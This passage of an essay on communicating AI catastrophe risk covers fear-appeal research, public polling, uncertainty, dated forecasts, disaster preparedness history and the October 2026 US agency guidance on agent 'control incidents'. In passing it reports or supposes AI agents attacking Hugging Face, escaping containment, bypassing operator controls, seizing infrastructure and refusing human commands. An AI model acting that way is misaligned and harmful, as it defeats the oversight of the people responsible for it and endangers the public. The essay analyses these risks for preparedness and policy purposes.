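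Suppose a leaflet says that AI-aided hackers could cut off the power for three days. In Witte's model, a reader first judges how bad that would be and whether it could happen to them. They ignore the leaflet unless they feel threatened, in which case they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they could do it (together, their efficacy belief). A reader who thinks stored water would help, and has room for it, fills some bottles. A reader who thinks nothing would help is still frightened, so they deny the danger, avoid the subject or get angry with whoever wrote the leaflet. A more frightening leaflet would only strengthen this second reader's denial.

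One of the earliest experiments on fear fits the model. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students talks on dental hygiene that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. By the students' own reports, a net 36% moved towards the advice after the mildest talk, compared with 8% after the most frightening one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified defensive reactions that included not paying attention, turning against the speaker and playing down the threat.

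Later experiments have given more favourable results for fear appeals. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples from 127 papers, covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Fear also seems to work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, so it may be better at getting people to buy a radio than to replace their stored water every six months.

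Critics think these results overstate how well fear appeals work. Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued in 2018 that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and many other researchers replied to their paper, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* recounts. An earlier reanalysis by Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and Robert Ruiter covered the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

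Measuring behaviour matters because opinions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people had a tetanus vaccination. In a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, frightening pictures of sick children increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

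Some researchers prefer to tell people what they gain by acting. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in support, but the advantage in those studies was tiny. The studies also compared messages about gains with messages about losses, which need not be frightening.

The evidence for giving people a workable action is therefore much better than the evidence for adding fear. The 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement may not carry over to a campaign about AI, because most of the experiments concerned health, where people usually know they could stop smoking or see a doctor even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. People reading a leaflet about human extinction have no such familiar remedy.

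### When there is little to do

Individuals can prepare for a blackout, but they can do almost nothing alone about an AI system that has defeated every attempt to contain it. When a reporter asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

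*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 American voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. This looks like the denial in Witte's model, but the headline is too harsh on these voters. Some may care a great deal and see no use in making AI a voting issue. Others may have said "likely" without much thought, or may have been more worried about immediate problems such as paying rent.

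A campaign can get round part of the difficulty by matching each danger to an action that really addresses it:

- "Hackers using AI could cut off power and card payments for several days. Keep three days of water and a battery radio at home."
- "Some researchers think a future AI system could escape human control and kill most people. No household can protect itself against that. You can ask your representative whether outside experts must test these systems."

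The message about power cuts closely resembles the health messages in the experiments. The message about extinction is honest, but its effect depends on whether people believe their representative will listen, and experiments on handwashing and smoking provide little evidence about that. Offering bottled water as an answer to both dangers would be misleading, even though it could easily make people feel more capable.

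Andreas Stuhlmüller rightly matches his list of household supplies to specific threats, namely attacks on power, payments and networks. But *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) shows how such advice changes as it spreads, since the headline refers to "experts" while the article describes one man's preparations. Stuhlmüller also recommends keeping a few weeks' spending in cash, which is reasonable for one household but could empty the cash machines if a million readers did it on the same weekend.

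A government could test its messages before spending millions on them. It could send a different leaflet to each of four random groups of households, combining a strong or mild description of the threat with or without specific instructions, then ask a month later how much water each household had. If 10% of households would normally have enough water, the government would need about 700 households in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The total of 2,800 is very few for a national campaign.

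### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Another objection to warnings about extinction is that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

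On a five-point scale, the catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily be due to chance.

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and in the larger third experiment it was close to zero and in the other direction. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones throughout.

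These are good experiments, and they make it hard to argue that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. Governments also have limited budgets and parliamentary time, even if voters can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

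*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of the institutional argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. That is plausible, but only a study of what governments and funders spent would settle it.

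Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the headlines but not their style, so their results can't show whether people would respond better to a scientist than to a chief executive, or to a calm message than to an emotional one.

### How frightened people already are

A campaign designer needs to know where the audience starts, and recent American polls seem to give wildly different answers:

| Poll | When | Who | Question | Result |
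|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was |
| POLITICO and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

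(The questions are paraphrased.) Part of the increase may be real, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the September polls followed dramatic warnings from AI companies. But much of it is probably due to how the questions were worded. People can be concerned about something that could happen while thinking it unlikely, just as they can worry about a house fire.

The Cato Institute cited the POLITICO poll in October when it warned against fear-driven emergency powers. Cato said 46% of Americans think it significantly or moderately *likely* that AI will destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), those people saw a significant or moderate *risk*. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that a significant risk without thinking extinction likely. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes POLITICO's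 own, more careful summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Cato's phrase "panicked sentiment" is stronger than these answers support.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. Most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A campaign that starts with AI-aided attacks would need to do less persuading than one that starts with autonomous agents, and the recommended supplies are the same for both.

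AI risk could become a partisan subject, which would make every later message harder to get across. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI could end humanity. Three years later the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In POLITICO's poll, however, 17% of both left and right thought the end of humanity almost certain. Neither party has firmly claimed the issue yet, so there is still time for a campaign that both can support.

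### Admitting uncertainty

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and officials may fear that saying so will make the public trust them less. The evidence suggests that the effect on trust depends on how they say it.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with another 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version said that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Another added a range, from a minimum of 1,413,000 to a maximum of 1,555,000, and a third said only that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

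| Version | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust when readers saw a range could have been due to chance, but the vague statement clearly reduced trust in the number. Its effect on trust in the writers was smaller and did not appear in the second experiment. Doubling or halving the width of the range in that experiment made little difference, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare it with.

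Those were facts about the past and present, but AI risk concerns the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They then compared current and predicted deaths in a British study of 2,309 people. Giving a range again had very little effect on trust, even for predictions, while a vague statement of uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

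Some people dislike ranges. An American study that Kerr and colleagues cite found that people had less trust in scientists who gave a range for future COVID-19 deaths. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies of environmental risks, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Losing the trust of a few people who dislike ranges still seems better than giving everyone a precise number that later turns out to be wrong.

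AI adds a problem that these experiments did not cover. Statisticians calculate the range around unemployment from a sample, but a range for AI catastrophe reflects disagreement between experts, who have no past catastrophes to count. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. An official could give people these numbers and make clear that nobody measured them by saying, "In a survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of human extinction or something as bad at 5% or less, and more than a third put it at 10% or more. These are opinions, and nobody can check them against past cases."

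### Warnings with a date

Some warnings about AI include a timeframe. In September 2026 Amodei feared that a swarm of runaway models could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. The anonymous insiders who spoke to reporters in October expected a major incident within a similar period, so both periods will have ended by late 2027.

A date makes a warning harder to put off acting on, and it lets people check whether the forecaster was right. But both of these warnings would be hard to check. Amodei described what a swarm *could* do, so a quiet year would not prove him wrong. The insiders predicted that something "major" would happen, but one reader might count a repeat of the Hugging Face attack while another would wait for a national blackout.

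A simple calculation shows what a listener should conclude if nothing happens. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist. If they are well informed, the event has the probability they give it, and if they are an alarmist, the true figure is 5%. The table shows how likely you should then think it that they are well informed:

| Forecast for each year | After one quiet year | After two quiet years | If the event happens in the first year |
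|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 15% | 92% |
| 20% | 46% | 41% | 80% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance gains more credibility if it happens than one who says 20%, but loses most of their credibility if two years pass without it. The forecaster who says 20% can be "wrong" several times and still deserve to be heard. Saying only that experts "expect" an incident puts them in the same position as the 60% forecaster, whatever probability they had in mind.

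People who hear a forecast on the news haven't usually evacuated or missed work, so research on false alarms applies to them only partly. Past predictions at least show how often a forecast date passes without the predicted event. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe and found that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They worried that these failures would weaken trust in climate science, but did not measure the effect. In 1990 Iben Browning, a business consultant, predicted a 50% chance of a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on or near 3 December. Seismologists rejected his forecast, but schools closed and residents bought supplies. No earthquake came, though the region still faces a real danger of one.

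A predicted date can also pass without disaster because people heeded the warning. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before 1 January 2000. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the danger was real. AI companies that prevent an attack will face the same doubts unless they publish evidence of what they stopped.

Anonymous warnings let employees speak without risking their jobs, but they have a different weakness, which is that nobody can look up how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out. At The Curve, a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in October, AI company employees spoke on condition of anonymity. The Cato Institute reports that one speculated about swarms of agents taking hospital systems offline, and another forecast that agents would gain control of weapons and refuse human commands.

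A better warning would read: "We think there is a 20% chance that by 1 October 2027 an AI-aided attack will cut off power or card payments for at least 100,000 people for more than a day. We will review this forecast on that date." The forecaster should publish the review even if it is embarrassing. Officials can use the time before that date to test their plans, which is useful whether or not the attack comes.

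### Governments, scientists and companies

The public has the least trust in AI companies, even though they know the most about their own systems. Quinnipiac University Poll found that only 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none. Trust in businesses' use of AI has fallen, particularly among the young. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

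People should give more weight to warnings that go against the speaker's interests, since companies can profit from alarm as well as from silence. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts but not when he argued for weaker ones. By this standard, the most believable part of the September warnings was Sam Altman's announcement, reported by Kommersant, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. That evidence is still imperfect, because a company may have several reasons to delay a share sale.

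Governments can tell people what to do and send help if something goes wrong, but they also have their own interests. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In an earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone who holds that view may hear advice to buy bottled water as an excuse for not regulating. Governments can also weaken their message by being timid, as British ministers did when they launched their household campaign quietly to avoid alarming anyone.

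Scientists start with more public trust. The Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. But Pew asked about scientists in general, and many leading AI researchers work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for computing power. They should disclose these ties whenever they speak about risk.

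Scientists also disagree about which AI risks to warn people about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. This is far from a consensus, so a spokesperson would be wrong to say that scientists agree on the greatest danger.

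It would probably be best for independent scientists to describe the danger and how much they disagree about it, using evidence from AI companies, and for local emergency managers to explain what to do. Emergency managers already do this for storms and have nothing to gain from the price of AI shares. RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, partly through credible safety commitments from AI companies. Commitments that outsiders can check would help a public campaign more than a better slogan, because they would give people a reason to believe it.

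### Rules for a long campaign

Rules labeled "strong" below are supported by several good experiments. Those labeled "weak" are based on polls, reasoning or a few imperfect studies, so a campaign should test them first.

| Rule | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pair each danger with an action that works and that people can take | Tannenbaum's meta-analysis and the reanalysis by Kok's team, mostly on health | Strong for household advice; weak for political action |
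| Don't add fear for its own sake | Few studies measured behaviour, and they disagree | Weak |
| Mention extreme risks without fearing that people will stop caring about present harms | Three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi | Strong for immediate opinions; weak for government priorities |
| Give a range instead of saying vaguely that a number is uncertain | van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues in 12 countries | Strong for statistics; weak for experts' guesses about AI |
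| Begin with people misusing AI, which the public already fears more | One question by Quinnipiac University Poll | Weak |
| Give every dated forecast a probability, a definition and a public review | Arithmetic and past failed predictions | Weak |
| Let independent scientists explain the danger and emergency managers explain what to do | Polls about trust, which did not test messages | Weak |

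## Whether preparedness reduces harm or mainly reassures

A government that hands out torches and publishes contingency plans may be saving lives, or it may mainly be protecting itself from criticism. Researchers can test this by comparing places hit by disasters of similar strength. If preparedness reduces harm, places with better warnings, shelters and plans should suffer fewer deaths and smaller losses. If it mainly reassures, people in those places should worry less and criticise officials less, but deaths and losses should be no lower.

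The same measure can reduce harm for some people and only reassure others. A siren might save hundreds of people on the coast but give false comfort to a village that can't hear it. Reassurance is harmless in itself and can help people sleep better, but it becomes harmful if it leads them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided or to stop asking anyone to remove the danger.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

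The best evidence that preparedness reduces harm comes from coastal Bangladesh. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* is the source for the first two death tolls below, and *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* is the source for the others.

| Cyclone | Year | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola | 1970 | About 300,000 |
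| Gorky | 1991 | About 139,000 |
| Sidr | 2007 | About 3,500 |
| Amphan | 2020 | About 20 |

Bangladesh's government and the Red Crescent founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme in 1972 to warn coastal villages and help with rescue. Cyclone Gorky still killed 139,000 people in 1991, many of whom had nowhere safe to go. Caryn Bern and colleagues surveyed survivors' households soon afterwards and found that 22% of people who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. People near such buildings may also have been safer for other reasons, but those are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

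After cyclones in 1960 and 1961, Bangladesh's government built 132 two-storey offices before 1970 whose upper floors doubled as shelters, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*. That was far too few for a coast with millions of people, and the country built many more after Cyclone Gorky in 1991. An AI emergency plan that provides alerts but no backup water or power would repeat the mistake made before Gorky, when people were warned but had too few shelters.

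The table overstates what warnings and shelters achieved. Sidr came ashore near a large mangrove forest, which absorbed part of the surge, and Amphan did most of its damage in India. Bangladesh had also grown richer. A fairer comparison is Cyclone Nargis, which hit neighbouring Myanmar six months after Sidr. Myanmar had few shelters, its military government gave little useful warning, and more than 130,000 people died or went missing. This comparison is also imperfect because Nargis crossed an unusually low and crowded delta, but preparedness probably saved many thousands of lives during Sidr.

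*The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* attributes more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009 to Cyclones Gorky and Nargis. Preparedness therefore matters most in a handful of very large storms, and a country may go decades without finding out whether its system works. Average death rates can also hide people whom the system fails. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that women there were expected by custom to stay indoors and look after children and the elderly, so many evacuated late, and women died at higher rates than men.

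### Countries with and without warning systems

The United Nations reported in 2022 that countries with limited warning-system coverage had eight times the disaster mortality of countries with substantial coverage, according to Global Issues' *Disaster risk reduction* (2022). WMO and UNDRR (2024) put the ratio at nearly six, as does UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025).

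These ratios are a poor measure of the effect of warnings, because countries with good warnings are usually richer. Fewer than half of the least developed countries had a multi-hazard warning system in 2022. If sturdier houses and better hospitals alone would cut deaths in rich countries to a third, warnings would account for only a twofold difference instead of a sixfold one. The figures also rely on governments' reports about their own systems. WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) counts 119 countries that report having a multi-hazard system, but such a system may reach few people.

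A comparison over time avoids some of this. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) found that deaths from floods and storms fell by 73% between 2000–09 and 2014–23 in countries with health early warning systems, and by 21% in countries without them. Each group is compared with its own past, so lasting differences in wealth or safety between the groups don't distort the result. But governments that introduce warnings may also be improving roads and housing, and a single disaster in the first decade, such as Cyclone Nargis, could exaggerate a group's later fall in deaths.

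### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Early data from the pandemic suggested that preparedness did not reduce deaths. In October 2019 a group of American and British organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their readiness for an epidemic and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Within months both had among the highest death rates in the world. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship was weak, but countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths.

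Part of the explanation is that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely. Suppose that 100 people per million die in a country that records 90% of deaths, and 200 per million die in one that records 30%. The first reports 90 deaths per million and the second 60, so the safer country looks more dangerous. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for this and for national income, and found that a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate over the first 100 days and a 9% lower rate over 300 days.

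Timing also mattered, since the virus reached rich, well-connected countries early. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and death rates early on in the major EU countries and Britain. The correlation disappeared by the end of 2020 and reached −0.55 by July 2021. Vaccines may explain some of the reversal, since richer countries received them first.

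Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, add that highly ranked countries had older populations. Age may matter less in comparisons of countries with good records. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age hardly changed countries' ranking. Excess mortality fell as income rose, however, so high GHSI scores may partly reflect wealth.

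Not all the corrected studies found that preparedness helped. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators adjusted for under-reporting and age in 177 countries and territories, and reported in 2022 that preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted their government and each other did have fewer infections. Early results exaggerated the failure of preparedness, but the later ones give only moderate evidence that it helped.

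Scores of this kind mostly measure laboratories, laws and plans, all of which a president can ignore. The World Internet Conference's assessment of countries' AI arrangements has the same weakness.

### Civil defence against nuclear attack

In the 1950s American schoolchildren watched *Duck and Cover*, a government film in which a cartoon turtle hides in its shell and pupils drop under their desks when they see a nuclear flash. A desk can shield people from flying glass, which can cause injuries many miles from a nuclear explosion, but it is no protection close to the bomb, and later generations mocked the film for that reason. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, the shock wave broke thousands of windows and injured about 1,500 people. Yulia Karbysheva, a teacher who had seen the flash, told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. She stayed standing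 and was seriously cut, but none of the pupils were.

The film's advice was therefore sound for many children and useless for others, and it presented nuclear war to all of them as something like a fire. That suited the government, because people who thought they could survive a nuclear war were more likely to accept a policy that risked one. Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, describes how civil defence strategists began planning within months of the end of the Second World War to mobilise the public for a third.

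Britain's equivalent was *Protect and Survive*, a booklet the government put on sale in 1980. It told households to lean doors against an inside wall, cover them with bags of earth or sand, and live behind them with 14 days of food and water. This would have reduced some people's exposure to fallout. But the British Medical Association concluded in 1983 that the health service could not cope with the casualties of a single one-megaton bomb, and that official casualty estimates for a larger attack were too low. The booklet misled readers most by leaving out that a family that followed every instruction might emerge after two weeks to find no working hospital, water supply or food deliveries.

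Advice about AI emergencies would make the same mistake if it presented stored water as protection against every danger from AI.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke calls a plan a "fantasy document" if its main effect is to show that an organisation is in control, rather than to work in practice. Clarke's *Mission Improbable* examines plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, cleaning up enormous oil spills and delivering American mail after a nuclear war. In the early 1980s, members of a congressional committee examining the postal plan asked who would still be alive to write or read letters.

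Before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Alaska's oil industry had claimed that it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons in about two months. Clarke explains in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that the industry assumed skimmers would collect 1,000 of every 4,000 barrels and crews would recover another 1,500 from the shore, for a total of 62.5%. By his account, no response in open water had ever recovered even 20%. The planners had applied what worked for small spills in sheltered water to a huge spill at sea.

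When BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010, Clarke predicted another failure. He was right about the skimmers, which collected about 3% of the oil by the US government's estimate, though engineers captured about 17% directly at the well. BP's response plan had listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the animals to protect, and named a wildlife expert who had died four years before BP filed the plan.

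Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, describes the conditions that produce such plans. An organisation faces a rare disaster that nobody knows how to handle, and must reassure regulators, courts, neighbours or protesters before it can carry on. It also has experience of smaller disasters, so its experts present the rare one as a larger version of those. The experts need not be lying. Power companies, for example, were good at restoring electricity after storms, and they adapted their storm plans for nuclear accidents.

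Developers of advanced AI meet all of these conditions. They know how to deal with ordinary hacking but have never dealt with a system that resists every attempt to contain it, and they need governments to let them continue.

It is less clear whether fantasy documents make disasters worse. Guillén points out that Clarke wavers between two answers. In one, the plans change nothing because staff ignore them. In the other, staff who believe in the plan become less watchful and put less effort into prevention. Guillén suspects the second is right but thinks Clarke's book should have supported it better.

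### The levee effect

Even protection that works can increase losses. In the 1940s the American geographer Gilbert White noticed that people built more on flood plains once levees protected them. Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from one in 10 each year to one in 100, and the number of homes behind it grows from 100 to 2,000. The expected number of flooded homes then doubles, from 10 a year to 20. The levee may still be worth having, because the new residents gain from living there.

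Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues found this pattern along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where neighbouring areas have had different levels of flood protection since the 1960s. Population grew faster in the better-protected areas, and a smaller proportion of people died in the less protected areas during the 2017 floods. They compared only four areas, so other local differences could explain part of the result.

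For AI, the closest parallel would be a water company that gives AI agents control of more pumps because it has a manual backup. If the backup can run only 20 pumps and the agents come to control 200, the company is more vulnerable than before. Household supplies probably have much less of this effect, since developers would not base a decision to release a dangerous AI system on whether families own torches.

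### What voters reward

Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not in counties where it had spent more on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

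Voters notice a relief cheque more easily than damage that preparedness prevented, often years after the politician who funded it left office. Criticism after disasters also encourages governments to favour relief. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the focus on relief grew partly because people had blamed the government for failing victims after events such as Hurricane Andrew.

The same study is a common source for the claim that a dollar of preparedness saves $15. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending ($6.7 million) reduced damage by $49.4 million in the next four-year election cycle, or about $7.37 per dollar. They reached about $15 by adding the benefits in later cycles, with allowances for interest and for defences wearing out.

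The $15 figure is good evidence for flood defences, which the United Nations would call prevention, but much weaker evidence for drills and stored water. The study counted flood protection as preparedness, and spending meant to improve emergency response, such as training for first responders, showed no clear effect of its own. The study measured only damage to property and crops, so it would have missed the benefit of a programme that saved lives without reducing that damage.

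### The argument over Y2K

Fixing computers before 1 January 2000 is the best-known example of work whose success nobody can see. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Americans alone spent about $100 billion on the problem, by the US Commerce Department's estimate, and little went wrong.

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the Y2K repair effort was wasted, because countries and small businesses that did little also had few failures. Defenders reply that programmers found real faults in testing, and that countries which spent little relied less on computers and often ran software that others had already fixed. Missed faults also show what could have happened. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening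 results.

Repairing critical systems before Y2K probably did prevent serious harm, but the experience of those who started late suggests that firms could have waited to fix many minor systems until they broke. Most of the work went into preventing failures, not preparing to cope with them. Governments also opened emergency command centres and prepared to work on paper, but so little went wrong that night that they learned almost nothing about whether those measures would have helped.

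An AI company that closes a flaw that let agents escape could test whether the fix was needed by having outside testers run the old version in a sealed copy of the network and record what the agents do. The results would be much more convincing than a year without incidents.

### Whether planning for the aftermath weakens prevention

People who want stricter control of AI have reason to be suspicious of plans for the aftermath. A developer can answer a demand to slow down by pointing to its containment plan, as an oil company could point to its spill skimmers, and its own staff may come to believe the plan too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to shape the laws that American leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe. Shaping those laws in advance does not make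 a catastrophe less likely, and a company has less reason to fear a catastrophe if it expects to survive the political response.

Preparedness can also alarm a rival. During the Cold War, some strategists worried that a superpower able to protect its cities would be more willing to start a war, or would at least appear so. The Canadian preface to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Little Harbor Report* (1969) addresses this concern, arguing that Canada, as a smaller country, could expand civil defence without upsetting the balance between the great powers. A government that believed it could survive an AI accident might similarly take more risks in a race to build advanced systems.

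However, people often take a danger more seriously once they see what surviving it would involve. The official booklet *Protect and Survive* was meant to help people live through a nuclear war, but the historian E. P. Thompson answered it with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, and anti-nuclear campaigners used the official advice as evidence that the policy was mad. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose from a few thousand in 1979 to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. In 1982 the government dropped a national civil defence exercise after many local councils refused to take part. The planned arrival of American cruise missiles was probably a bigger cause of the protests, but the booklet clearly failed to calm people.

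After the accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each nuclear plant. Clarke and Perrow use the Shoreham plant on Long Island to show how organisations justify increasingly complex systems with plans based on little or no experience. But the requirement also allowed local officials to object. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate its residents safely, and the state backed it. The plant cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. Whether or not closing it was wise, the duty to prepare gave local people a way to stop a risk they did not accept.

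Experiments on climate change offer some evidence about whether preparing for a risk makes ordinary people less willing to prevent it. Amanda Carrico and colleagues gave Americans information about adapting to climate change and found little sign that it reduced their support for cutting emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues told some German participants about a technology that might cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and those participants spent slightly more on offsetting their own emissions than the others did. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI, though it would be easy to show people advice about household supplies and then ask whether they want stricter regulation. Such an experiment would provide little evidence about companies, which have much more money at stake.

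Supporters of preparedness often want prevention too. In September 2024 a group of AI scientists that included Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes. They also asked for safety guarantees from developers. Planning for the aftermath can also improve prevention if a disaster makes new laws possible. The year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required new oil tankers to have double hulls.

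Who decides whether the plan is good enough probably matters most. A developer that judges its own plan can easily use it as an excuse to continue. Requiring a plan strengthens prevention if an outside body can reject it and stop the activity, as at the Shoreham nuclear plant.

### Testing a plan

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and bypasses its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the practices, which cover five stages from preparation to reporting. They are a good case for testing whether preparedness reduces harm because they address loss of control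 directly.

| Test | Sign of a fantasy document | The October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan assume that things go badly? | Everything works the first time | Pass: companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often |
| Does it rest on experience of similar events? | Methods borrowed from smaller emergencies | Partial: they build on guidance for ordinary cyber incidents |
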